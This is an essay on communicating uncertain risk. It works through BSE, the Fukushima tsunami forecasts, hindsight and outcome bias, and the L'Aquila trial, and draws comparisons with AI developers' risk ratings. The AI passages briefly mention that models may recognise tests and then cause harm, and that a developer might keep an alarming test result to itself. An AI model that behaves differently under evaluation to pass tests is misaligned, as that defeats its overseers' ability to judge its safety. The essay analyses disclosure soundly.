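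On 10 May 1990 vets found a similar disease in a domestic cat, and researchers later showed that it was BSE. Its spread to a new species made it look less like scrapie. On 16 May the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The same day the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, announced that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could safely eat British beef.

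The cat's case should have changed the estimate. If the adviser in the example above had lowered the probability of the scrapie theory from 90% to 50% and changed nothing else, the estimated chance of BSE infecting people would have risen from about 2% to about 10%. More evidence followed in September 1990, when the government announced that researchers had transmitted BSE to a pig, and in March 1992, when it announced that they had also transmitted it to marmosets, which are small monkeys.

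The government didn't hide these results, and it sometimes acted on them quickly, banning the offal from all animal feed as soon as it announced the pig result. But according to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government never told the public that the perceived likelihood of transmission to humans had changed. Unlike specialists, most people couldn't work out what an infected cat or monkey meant for the risk of eating beef, so hearing about the animals without a revised estimate did little to help them decide what to eat.

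Officials could also say truthfully that there was no evidence of anyone catching BSE, but for several years this was little reason to think beef was safe. A later study of a cluster of cases in the village of Queniborough suggested that the human disease takes 12 to 15 years to appear, so someone infected in 1986 would typically fall ill between 1998 and 2001. In 1990, therefore, there would have been few or no human cases even if beef was dangerous. People needed to know about this delay to see how weak the reassurance was.

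Some doctors inside government tried to get the uncertainty acknowledged. Deirdre Hine, the chief medical officer for Wales from 1990, and her colleagues told the Department of Health that they were unhappy with its categorical statements about beef. A medical officer there replied that he saw no particular Welsh "angle" and was surprised that they put so much effort into challenging more senior colleagues.

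On 20 March 1996 the government announced that its scientific advisers had linked a new form of CJD in young people to BSE. The advisers thought the victims had probably been exposed before the offal ban of 1989. The first known victim, Stephen Churchill, had died in May 1995, aged 19. On the day of the announcement the chief medical officer, by then Sir Kenneth Calman, recorded a message for the public that ended, "I myself will continue to eat beef". A week later the European Union banned exports of British beef.

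### What the Phillips Inquiry found

In December 1997 a new government set up an inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. Its 16-volume report, published in October 2000, found that the previous government had not lied. That government had believed the risk to humans was remote, and so was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. Many of the people who ran the policy could see, objectively, that it might happen, but the Independent's *Public misled over BSE* quotes the inquiry as saying: "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen".

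The BSE Inquiry's finding most relevant to a duty to disclose is that, until 1996, people cited the Southwood report as though it had shown the risk to be remote "as a matter of scientific certainty, rather than provisional opinion". Ministers made matters worse by going beyond what their officials had advised. The public often heard that beef was safe without hearing that this depended on the precautions. According to the inquiry, such statements gave the impression that BSE couldn't infect people, which was a significant reason why the public felt betrayed in 1996.

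The inquiry said the object of the whole approach was "sedation". That approach could affect decisions as well as speeches. After the offal ban, officials had to consider whether schoolchildren should go on dissecting cows' eyes, which are extensions of the brain. The ban didn't mention eyes because nobody ate them, and some officials argued that it would be inconsistent to stop children dissecting something that was still legal to eat. Scotland advised schools against the dissections in February 1990, but England didn't do so until December 1992, partly because civil servants kept revising the wording.

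By Pennington's count, people with medical, veterinary or scientific training made 38 of the 59 mistakes that the inquiry attributed to individuals, while ministers made four, so politicians' ignorance of science can't explain most of them. The chief medical officers of England and Scotland also told the public that beef was safe without adding that this was so only if all the controls were working, although they had the training to understand that caveat.

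The inquiry's advice was addressed to advisers as well as ministers. It warned expert committees against softening what they say about a risk for fear of alarming the public. It also wrote that "Uncertainty can justify action". A government that accepts this can take precautions while admitting that they may be unnecessary.

### Jensen's diagnosis

In *BSE in the UK* (2004), Jensen argues that the failure began with the working party's own risk assessment, whereas most accounts describe a sound scientific report that politicians misused. The assessment didn't make clear how its conclusions followed from its evidence, so its description of the risk and its recommendations were ambiguous. Officials then repeated these faults when they spoke to the public, and made them worse by not mentioning the uncertainty.

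Jensen calls advice transparent when it sets out its factual claims, its value judgements and the reasoning that leads from them to the recommendations, which takes more than publishing documents. The working party left its attitude to uncertainty implicit. Any recommendation about a doubtful danger includes a judgement about how much trouble and expense the doubt justifies. Two committees could agree that a risk is remote, yet one might advise destroying every suspect animal and the other waiting for more research. If a committee doesn't explain that judgement, a minister can't tell whether its precautions are a response to a real danger or a formality.

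The word "remote" was also ambiguous. It could describe the chance that BSE can infect humans at all, or the chance that a particular person who eats beef will die of it. BSE did turn out to infect humans, but fewer than 200 people in the UK have died of it, or roughly one in 300,000 of a population of about 57 million. The estimate is therefore easier to defend today under the second meaning. In 1989 nobody could have known that the death toll would be so low, and the precautions probably helped to keep it down.

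Jensen's account explains why the caveats were so easy to lose. The working party gave them as a general warning beside its conclusion, not as part of it. If it had written that the risk was remote provided BSE behaved like scrapie, and that nobody had tested whether it did, readers would have known what news to watch for and would have recognised the infected cat as evidence against the estimate.

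This doesn't entirely excuse the officials. "Extremely serious" is plain English, and ministers could have asked the committee what it was worried about. The government created the Food Standards Agency partly in response to BSE, and the agency holds its board meetings in public, but this didn't solve the problem. Jensen examined how the agency handled the possibility that sheep had caught BSE, and found that despite its commitment to openness, it didn't make all of its assumptions and reasoning clear.

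### Did officials act reasonably on what they knew?

Sir Richard Packer, the senior civil servant at the agriculture ministry from 1993 to 2000, defends the officials. He writes that until 20 March 1996 scientific opinion, "with scarcely a qualified dissentient", held that BSE was unlikely to affect human health. He rejects the popular story of lies and cover-ups, and says the inquiry's evidence showed that secrecy was not an issue, apart from one incident in 1987.

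The inquiry agreed with much of this. Phillips found that officials withheld information for the first six months after BSE was discovered but concealed nothing afterwards. In 1987 a senior government vet stopped a colleague from publishing findings about the disease because of "possible effects on exports and the political implications". Pennington, who is harsher than Packer, reads the inquiry as concluding that the government mostly took the right precautions, but too late and not thoroughly enough.

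Packer overstates how united the scientists were. The chief veterinary research officer in Northern Ireland doubted that BSE was scrapie in cattle, and said so at the European Commission's scientific meetings. Two microbiologists at Leeds, Richard Lacey and Stephen Dealler, said publicly that a disease that had spread to cats might spread to people. A parliamentary committee harshly criticized Lacey in 1990. The inquiry later judged that some of the pair's conclusions were speculative or extreme and some were wrong, but that much of what they said had proved right. It thought the alarm they caused had done some good.

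If Packer is right that nearly every qualified scientist thought a human risk unlikely, officials were justified in believing that the risk was low, but not in leaving out how little evidence there was. An expert can believe that something is unlikely and still know that the belief rests on an untested theory. Packer himself separates whether decisions were sound from whether officials were "appropriately frank about the risks to the public". His evidence about scientific opinion is a good answer to the first question. Southwood's own warning is the best evidence on the second, since officials could have been frank by adding one more sentence.

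The ministry's position made that sentence harder to say, because it had to promote the interests of farmers and slaughterhouses as well as protect the public. The IRGC (2018), an international body that studies how institutions manage risk, thinks this conflict probably contributed to the ministry taking the "most optimistic view". An official in such a position can repeat only the reassuring half of a report without being dishonest, because someone who sincerely believes that half may not think the rest is important.

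Officials also feared that people would overreact. This was reasonable, because a collapse in beef sales would have ruined farmers even though the beef might have been safe. Jensen argues that the strategy was self-defeating because the public didn't find it trustworthy. But some people did trust it. At a 2001 meeting on the lessons of the inquiry, a participant who had run focus groups said that a surprising number of people thought the government wouldn't call something safe if it wasn't. The missing caveat mattered most for these people, because nothing else in the message would have made them cautious.

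### Forecasts that ran too high

Once scientists had linked BSE to the new human disease, variant CJD, they had to estimate how many people the disease would kill. The Independent reported in October 2000 that the government was planning a compensation trust for up to 134,000 victims, the highest number that scientists thought could develop it over the next 30 years. That upper limit is more than 650 times the number of people who have died from it.

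The estimates varied so widely because nobody knew how long the disease took to appear. Hansard (2001) records 86 deaths by February 2001, a number that could fit very different eventual totals. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone infected caught the disease 12 years earlier, and that incubation periods follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six years. If the average incubation period is 13.5 years, about 40% of those infected would already have died, so the eventual total would be 86/0.40, or about 215. If the average is 30 years, only 0.135% would have died by then, so the total would be 86/0.00135, or about 64,000.

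Genetics added to the doubt because everyone who had died so far had the same version of the gene for the protein involved, a version that about 40% of the British population have. The rest might be immune, or might just take longer to fall ill. Research on kuru, a related disease that spread in Papua New Guinea when people ate human brains, indicated that incubation periods depended on genetic type.

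*The BSE Inquiry* (2001), the Foundation for Science and Technology's summary of a meeting on the inquiry's lessons, records a disagreement about the government's forecasts. One speaker thought they were too cautious, because an incubation period of 12 to 15 years implied only a few hundred more deaths. Others replied that the uncertainties were so great that forecasters had to use a wide range of assumptions. The first speaker was much closer to the actual number, but the others were right about how little anyone knew in April 2001, because one village cluster is weak evidence for how the disease behaves in a whole population.

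The scientists gave 134,000 deaths as an upper limit, so a lower toll didn't prove them wrong as it would have if they had predicted that number. But the newspaper printed the figure without a lower limit or best guess. Readers in 2000 got the frightening half of an uncertain judgement, after the public had mostly heard the reassuring half in 1990. Both times, people couldn't tell how weak the basis was. The agriculture minister, Nick Brown, did better in February 2001, when he told MPs that he couldn't forecast the number of victims because nobody knew how many people were carrying the disease. His answer explained the uncertainty and implied that finding out how many people were carriers would reduce it.

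The high estimates probably did less harm than the low one. The government kept paying for research and introduced precautions such as removing white cells from donated blood, which became compulsory in November 1999. That cost money and may have prevented few deaths. But families who had eaten cheap beef in the 1980s also worried for years, and a forecaster who doesn't mention the lower end of the range is partly responsible for that.

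### What carries over to AI ratings

An AI company that rates its models' risk as "low" may be as sincere as the agriculture ministry was when it called the risk from BSE "remote". If so, checking whether the company is lying won't show whether the rating is any good. It is more useful to ask what the rating depends on and whether anyone has tested that. In 1989, most of the reassurance about BSE depended on the scrapie theory being right, much as most of the reassurance in August 2026 depended on Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities.

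Caveats get lost in much the same way. Southwood's published report included a warning, but ministers repeated only one word from the report. The claim that "beef is safe" left out the condition that slaughterhouses had to follow the rules. Anthropic's published report lists ways in which it could be wrong, but most journalists repeated only the word "low", without the condition that the company's safeguards have to work.

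The comparison is weaker in other respects. The ministry was a public body whose ministers answered to Parliament, and an inquiry eventually examined its files and questioned its staff. It also didn't sell beef, although its duty to support the industry gave it some of the same motives as a company that sells the models it assesses.

BSE was also a known disease that scientists could study in the laboratory. They disagreed about exactly what the infectious agent was, but they could inject it into animals and see what happened, and by July 1993 they had 100,000 cases in cattle to learn from. AI developers have no comparable experiments or cases for a catastrophe that has never happened. Officials who admitted doubt in 1990 could have said which experiments would settle it and roughly when to expect the results. AI developers often can't, so even an honest disclosure from them may have to be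 less specific.

Finally, people who worried about BSE could stop eating beef. When beef first came under suspicion, supermarkets cut the price to clear their stocks, and shoppers decided whether the saving was worth the risk. Giving up beef did not guarantee safety, though. Clare Tomkins, who fell ill with variant CJD in 1996, had been a vegetarian since 1985. With AI, people have no single product to give up, and someone who never uses a chatbot would still be exposed to a catastrophe.

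## Fukushima: a weak estimate as a warning and as an excuse

British ministers repeated a reassuring estimate of the risk from BSE without the warning that came with it. In the case of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, government scientists published a weak but alarming estimate in 2002 and acknowledged that they had little data. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), doubted the estimate and was still having it checked when a tsunami flooded the plant in March 2011.

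### Three earthquakes in 400 years

The Pacific floor slides under north-eastern Japan at the Japan Trench, off the coast. On 31 July 2002, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a government assessment of the earthquakes to expect there, *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について*. The most important part for Fukushima concerned "tsunami earthquakes", in which a fault slips so slowly that people may feel little shaking before a large wave arrives.

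The committee behind the assessment counted three of these along the trench in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, or one every 133 years. It assumed that they happen at random at that average rate. The chance of at least one in the next 30 years is then

1 − e^(−30/133) ≈ 20%

Each earthquake would break about 200 km of a zone 800 km long, so any particular stretch should have one about every 530 years, or a chance of about 6% in 30 years. The committee expected the next one to be about as large as the 1896 earthquake, which killed 22,000 people.

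None of the three earthquakes happened off Fukushima. The committee included that stretch anyway, because the trench has the same structure there and three cases were too few to show that such earthquakes occur only in certain places. This was reasonable, because a stretch that averages one such earthquake every 530 years has a 47% chance of going 400 years without one. Their absence from the record off Fukushima was therefore little reason to think the area safe.

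But the estimate was rough. The Tokyo High Court's 2025 judgment on TEPCO's executives describes a disagreement about the 1611 earthquake. One member thought it might have started off Hokkaido, but later withdrew the idea. Another had argued in print that an undersea landslide caused the wave, but went along with the general view in meetings. Leaving out the 1611 earthquake would reduce the count from three to two, and the estimate from 6% to just under 4%. Even if all three are counted, so few earthquakes are compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 1% to 15%. All these figures assume that the earthquakes can happen anywhere along the trench.

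### A caveat and a C

Disaster-planning officials at the Cabinet Office objected to the draft in writing. According to the High Court's judgment, they pointed out that the committee was forecasting earthquakes in places where none had occurred, and that it couldn't guarantee they would happen there. They wanted careful discussion before anyone spent large sums on such uncertain grounds. They would have preferred no publication, but it was too late, so they asked the committee to add to the preface. In the published version, the committee warns that its probabilities and magnitudes contain errors because records of past earthquakes are limited, and that anyone who uses them to plan for disasters must bear this in mind.

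The seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki, who worked on the assessment, saw this as interference. In The Japan Times' *State ignored predictions 10 years before 3/11 tsunami, says seismologist* (2016), he says he "felt pressure" and recalls that the secretariat added the paragraph just before release, and that a Cabinet Office official insisted that a different committee discuss tsunami prediction.

The officials were worried about money, but the caveat they asked for was true, and others wanted one too. A court ruling reproduced by Japan's science ministry (MEXT, 2026) describes a letter sent to the committee's chairman on 8 August 2002. The writer asked the committee to state that this assessment was far more uncertain than its earlier ones for other areas, and to leave what it didn't know as unknown. The chairman replied on 21 August that the committee recognised the problem. Five days later,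 the policy committee that oversaw the work discussed whether people also needed to know how precise each assessment was. A progress note from the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, *地震調査委員会における長期評価の確実度（信頼度）に関する取り組みについて*, traces the later grading system to that discussion.

The grades came out in March 2003, in the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *プレートの沈み込みに伴う大地震に関する長期評価の信頼度について*. They run from A (high reliability) through B (medium) and C (somewhat low) to D (low). The trench's tsunami earthquakes got these:

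| Part of the estimate | Grade | Rule behind the grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where | C | One to three known cases, and no way to tell where the next will be |
| How large | A | Three or more known cases |
| How likely | C | Two to four known cases |

So the assessment did carry a caveat, and its probability later got a C. Of the 18 kinds of earthquake the Headquarters graded, 11 got a better grade for probability, four others also got a C, and two got a D. The Headquarters explained that a C means new knowledge could change the probability greatly. It also said the grade shows how reliable the probability is, not how soon to expect the earthquake, so a C does not mean "unlikely".

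For six years, the 2002 assessment included the general caveat but not the grades, which were in a separate document. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's partial revision, *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価の一部改訂について* (2009), put the C grade in the same tables as the 20% and 6% estimates.

### From 5.7 metres to 15.7

TEPCO had its first chance to act within weeks. According to Kyodo News' *Gov’t scrapped proposed Fukushima tsunami simulation 9 yrs before crisis* (2018), the nuclear regulator told the company in August 2002 that it needed to simulate tsunami damage. TEPCO objected, citing a seismologist's research, and the regulator dropped the idea.

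The company relied instead on a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published that February. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) says the method gave a maximum water level of 5.7 metres, and that TEPCO raised pumps and made buildings more watertight to match. But *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*, a press report from after the accident, explains that the calculation included only areas where tsunamis had started in the past, which left a gap off Fukushima. The reassuring figure therefore depended on the same short record as the alarming one, and using it meant treating the absence of a known tsunami as a reason not to plan for one.

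In 2006 the government revised its earthquake guidelines for nuclear plants, and TEPCO had to recheck its plants. At a meeting in February 2008, staff gave senior executives a slide that raised the expected tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi from 5.5 metres to 7.7 or more. It also listed measures to consider, such as keeping spare pump motors and sealing doors better. The High Court's judgment records no questions about the tsunami, and the court concluded that the meeting had decided nothing.

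A TEPCO engineering subsidiary then took a model of the 1896 earthquake and moved it to where it would affect the plant most. It calculated a tsunami 15.707 metres high at the southern edge of the site. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres high, so the water there would be 5.7 metres deep.

On 10 June 2008, TEPCO's engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. Everyone who hadn't already heard the figure was astonished. The engineers estimated that a wall alone would have to be about 10 metres high, on top of the 10-metre ground, to keep the water out. They admitted that the 2002 committee hadn't given clear grounds for its view, but argued that it couldn't be ruled out scientifically and that experts who advised the regulator would insist on it. In a 2004 survey, seismologists had on average given a weight of 0.6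 to the view that tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that they couldn't happen off Fukushima.

The engineers also showed Muto a much more reassuring analysis, which estimated that a wave would reach the 13-metre-high ground at reactor 6 only once in 100,000 to a million years. This doesn't contradict the estimate of one earthquake every 530 years, because an earthquake in the right stretch wouldn't necessarily cause the worst wave at the plant. But the method was still experimental, so Muto had two weak estimates. He asked for more detail on the reassuring one, because its reliability would affect the decision on whether to build defences. He also told staff to look into permits for a breakwater, but didn't decide whether to build anything.

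On 31 July, TEPCO put the defences on hold and asked the civil engineers' society to study the question. *真実を隠すことはできない！ 正義を今、求めるこの手に* (Kaido, 2019), a presentation by a lawyer for the victims, calls this a way to buy time and points out that the owner of another plant, Tokai No. 2, did take measures based on the 2002 assessment. A former TEPCO vice president later told a court that it was "natural" to put the measures on hold, according to a Mainichi report in a collection at the University of Chicago. According to another report in the collection, a former TEPCO executive stated that his boss had abruptly postponed the work.

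Asking specialists to check a disputed forecast is normal, and the weakness that the Headquarters had graded C, too few earthquakes to show where the next would strike, was a real reason to want more research. But TEPCO didn't act on the 15.7-metre estimate because it was uncertain, and kept its defences at a level that assumed no such earthquake would happen off Fukushima, which was at least as uncertain. In February 2009 it repeated the old calculation with newer data and got 6.1 metres.

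TEPCO's timeline lists the question as "under consideration" until March 2011. On 7 March the company gave the regulator a paper stamped "handle with care". In it, TEPCO described studies suggesting a tsunami of up to 10 metres and promised a new assessment of the plant by October (AP, 2012). That height is close to the one calculated in 2008 for the sea in front of reactors 5 and 6, but well below the figure for the southern edge of the site.

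Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a wave about 14 metres high into the plant. The wave knocked out the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. According to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025), the tsunami left 18,500 people dead or missing, while nobody is recorded as having died directly from the nuclear accident. But tens of thousands had to leave their homes, and prosecutors linked the deaths of 44 elderly patients to the evacuation.

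The forecast was less accurate than the closeness of 14 and 15.7 metres suggests. An earthquake of magnitude 9.0 releases about 16 times as much energy as one of 8.2, the size the committee had expected. Size was the part of the estimate that got an A, but that grade meant only that the known tsunami earthquakes were a good guide to the next one of the same kind. It did not cover a much larger earthquake of a kind missing from the committee's list. TEPCO's own figure was far worse, though. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that planners had grossly underestimated the earthquake the plant needed to withstand.

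### The safety myth

Doubt about the forecast doesn't explain why TEPCO delayed even modest precautions, and in October 2012 the company gave another reason. Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012) quotes a TEPCO reform document on the fear that new measures against severe accidents would make people living near its plants think "there is a problem with the safety of current plants". Managers also worried that any action might strengthen the anti-nuclear movement, and that they would have to shut plants down until the work was finished.

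In Japan, the belief that nuclear plants were already safe enough is known as the "safety myth". A company tells a town that its plant is safe, then learns of a danger that a new sea wall would reduce. Building the wall would suggest that the plant hadn't been safe before, so the company leaves the danger alone and has to give the same assurance again the following year. If the company had admitted from the start that its estimates might change, it could have built the wall without contradicting itself.

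This account comes from a company that was trying to show it had reformed, and it concerns severe accidents in general, not the 15.7-metre estimate. Still, it fits what others found. In 2012 a parliamentary inquiry called the accident a "manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. In a 2014 report cited by International House of Japan (2026), the US National Research Council considered the lack of a strong safety culture an important contributing factor.

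AI developers could make the same mistake. When Anthropic changed its rating in August, Axios ran a headline with the words "AI risks rising". A company that feared such headlines could avoid them by leaving its old rating in place.

### Is a doubtful forecast enough to make harm foreseeable?

Japanese courts spent years deciding whether TEPCO's executives should have foreseen the tsunami. The executives' guilt or liability depended largely on how much they should have trusted the 2002 assessment.

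In the only criminal trial, three executives faced charges of professional negligence over the patients' deaths. Public prosecutors had dropped the case, but a citizens' panel forced a trial. According to Tokyo High Court (2023), the charge was that they could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the 10-metre ground but let the plant keep running without the protective measures they should have taken. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals final for Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro. The third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died. According to Newsday, the court held that the 2002 assessment was not considered reliable and that TEPCO's officials could not have predicted a tsunami of that size from it.

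TEPCO's shareholders had more success at first. They sued five former executives on the company's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, or about $90 billion. The total included 1.6 trillion yen for decommissioning and contaminated water, 7.1 trillion for compensation and 4.6 trillion for decontamination. The judges found the assessment scientifically reliable and concluded that the executives had a duty to order defences promptly. They found that the fifth executive, Akio Komori, had also failed in this duty, but only from about July 2010, when it might already have been too late to prevent the accident.

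On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the order. It weighed the enormous harm a nuclear accident can do against TEPCO's duty to supply electricity, and asked whether the tsunami was foreseeable enough to oblige the executives to act. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it wasn't a sufficient basis for rushing to build defences against a huge tsunami. The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, called the decision "logically contradictory" and said he intended to take the case to the Supreme Court.

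Both sides had good evidence about the assessment's reliability. In its favour, it came from the government's own expert committee, the surveyed seismologists leaned towards it, and TEPCO's engineers thought they couldn't get through the regulator's review without it. But the committee had based it on three earthquakes and had no geological evidence that such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima. Some scientists also thought that differences in the sediment along the trench affected where tsunami earthquakes occur, which would have undermined the claim that all stretches were alike. The High Court called this theory influential but a hypothesis.

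The courts disagreed less about the science than about how much certainty a duty to act requires. That should depend on what the action costs. A C-grade forecast may not be enough to require a 10-metre wall at once, but it could be enough to require sealing some doors, and very little certainty is needed to justify telling the regulator. The High Court's ruling that the executives didn't have to pay 13.3 trillion yen therefore doesn't settle whether TEPCO should have told anyone about the 15.7-metre estimate. Residents were still entitled to compensation, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for accident damage whether or not it was at fault.

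The rulings may tempt scientists to leave out the weaknesses of their warnings, since stating them can help people who ignored a warning defend themselves in court. Under California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable", an AI company could similarly cite a researcher's statement that "nobody has a good model" in its defence. But if the company itself publishes a "low" rating and warns that its models may recognise tests, it will find it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen a model passing the tests and then causing harm.

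### Telling people about a doubt, or waiting because of it

In the summer of 2008, TEPCO could have told people near the plant that a disputed government forecast implied a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres there, while the plant's defences were designed for less than 6. It could have said that it had asked engineers to check the forecast, and explained what it would do in the meantime. This would have made public the same doubt that TEPCO acted on privately. Residents, the regulator and the prefecture's governor could then have asked why the check would take three years, or whether the plant should run at full power until it was done.

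TEPCO had reasons to fear that conversation. Its two Fukushima plants produced the equivalent of about 23% of the electricity its region used. Because the forecast was weak, frightened residents might have demanded a shutdown over a tsunami that would never come. But TEPCO could also be wrong about the danger, and the residents would have to live with the consequences.

Waiting for better evidence can be sensible if somebody sets a deadline and takes cheap precautions until then. A rough calculation shows how much those precautions might have been worth. Take one earthquake every 530 years in the stretch off Fukushima, multiply by the seismologists' average weight of 0.6, and suppose that one in ten of those earthquakes would flood the plant (a figure I made up). Over three years, the chance of a flood is

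3 × (1/530) × 0.6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.034%

At 13.3 trillion yen of damage, the expected loss is about 4.5 billion yen, or $30 million. An experimental analysis that TEPCO had received in 2004 put the chance of a 10-metre wave at reactor 4 at just under one in 100,000 a year. With that estimate, the expected loss over three years is still about 400 million yen, or nearly $3 million. These calculations rely on hindsight, because nobody knew the damage figure in 2008. But the two estimates of the flood risk, which differ by a factor of more than ten, both justify some spending on precautions. TEPCO's staff had suggested spare motors and better seals in February 2008.

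An AI developer that gets an alarming result from an unreliable test has much the same choice. It can keep using the model while it runs more tests, and not disclose the result until it is sure. Or it can tell the regulator or the public what it found and why it doubts the result, and limit how it uses the model until the new tests are done. OpenAI came closer to the second option when it slowed the release of its Astra model.

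## Who is blamed when an unlikely failure happens

Suppose a company puts the risk of an accident at 1%, and the accident happens. The accident is evidence against the estimate but doesn't prove it wrong, because events with a 1% chance happen about once in a hundred cases. What people should conclude depends on how much they trusted the company's method beforehand.

Say that observers thought there was a 90% chance that the method was sound and the true risk was 1%, and a 10% chance that the method was poor and the true risk was 20%. Before the accident, they should have put its overall probability at

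0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

Two of those 2.9 percentage points come from the possibility that the method was poor, so after the accident the chance that it was poor is 2/2.9, or about 69%. Observers who had been 99% sure that the method was sound should now put that chance at about 17%. If the accident hadn't happened, the first group's estimate would have fallen only from 10% to about 8%, because even a poor method usually doesn't lead to an accident.

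It is reasonable to trust an estimator much less after a single failure. But psychologists have found that people tend to conclude, unreasonably, that anyone could have seen the failure coming and that a sensible risk was foolish because it turned out badly.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate, after an event, how predictable it was. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that said how the event had ended, and each group was told a different ending.

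Students who didn't know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect was proportionally stronger for unlikely outcomes; for example, the estimate for one ending rose from 6.3% to 12.3%.

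People can legitimately learn from an outcome, as the Bayesian example shows. But most of the endings in the experiment were false, and the false ones also raised people's estimates. In a second experiment, people still overestimated when Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, which is what judges and inquiries have to try to do.

The evidence is less solid than the paper's fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists three replications. A 2021 replication with 890 participants found the bias, but the other two did not.

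Outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out, can occur even when everyone knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 American students about a 55-year-old man with heart pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

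The students knew everything relevant that the doctor knew, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the decision from the man's death. Across seven pairs of cases like this one, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The sample was tiny, and each student rated both versions, so some repeated their earlier answers. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the two versions differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and still differed by 0.64 among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

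This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that being open about a risk will protect them from blame. Every participant knew about the doctor's 8% risk, and approval still disappeared when the patient died. However, a rating of −0.05 is neutral, so the average student didn't condemn the doctor. Neither experiment tested whether people would judge a doctor more harshly for hiding the risk.

### "Unlikely" and "20%"

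The wording of a forecast also affects the forecaster's reputation. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark had 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast that lava might flow 3.5 km. Some read that this was "unlikely", some that it had a "20% likelihood", and others read both, in one order or the other. All the participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone that far, and then gave their ratings again.

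Every version lost credibility, "unlikely" the most and "20% likelihood" the least. Adding the number in brackets after the word was worse than giving the number alone. In a second experiment, with 243 people and a scenario about a flood or forest fire, "10–30%" kept about as much credibility as "20%", and both kept more than "unlikely". In a third, with 246 people, the width of the range made no clear difference.

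Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" makes people focus on the event not happening. In earlier studies, people looked at a chart of possible outcomes and completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "impossible". So an expert who says "unlikely" and means one chance in five can seem to have ruled the event out.

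A developer that rates catastrophic risk as "very low" may therefore lose more credibility after a disaster than one that gives a number. But *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found the reverse when the low-probability event did not happen, with words then being more credible than numbers. Since most unlikely events don't happen, an expert who says "unlikely" instead of giving a number usually benefits, but occasionally loses a lot of credibility.

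### L'Aquila: on trial for a reassurance

On 6 April 2009, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy. Small tremors had been shaking the area for months. On 31 March, a day after a magnitude 4 tremor, a government committee on major risks met in the town, and some of those present gave reassuring interviews afterwards. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison.

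The seven defendants were charged with assessing the earthquake risk negligently and giving the public incomplete and misleading information about it. Many scientists believed that the court had punished them for failing to predict the earthquake. Scotti, in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, goes through the judge's almost 1,000 pages of reasons and shows that this is wrong, because the judge accepted that nobody could have predicted it.

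The minutes of the meeting described stronger tremors as "extremely unlikely". The judge reasoned that if science can't predict earthquakes, it can't predict their absence either, so the defendants had no basis for sounding so certain. According to Physics World, he also wrote that they had uncritically taken part in a "media operation" ordered by the head of the department, Guido Bertolaso.

To convict the defendants of manslaughter, the judge also had to find that the reassurance had caused deaths. He considered what the victims had done during earlier tremors, whether they had heard the committee's conclusions, and what they did afterwards. The convictions covered the deaths of people who usually took precautions but stayed indoors that night because of what they had heard. They didn't cover the death of an elderly woman who always slept near her door, because her roof fell too quickly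 for any warning to have saved her. Eos reports that the accusation concerned 29 of the deaths.

Psychologists have used the verdict as an example of hindsight bias. Bernstein et al. (2016) write in *Looking Backward and Forward* that the court probably claimed the group "should have known" more than it did. This misdescribes the charge, but hindsight could still have influenced the verdict. The judge had to decide whether a risk assessment was careful enough, and a hurried meeting looks worse after 300 people have died. If the tremors had faded, the same meeting and interviews would have led to no trial.

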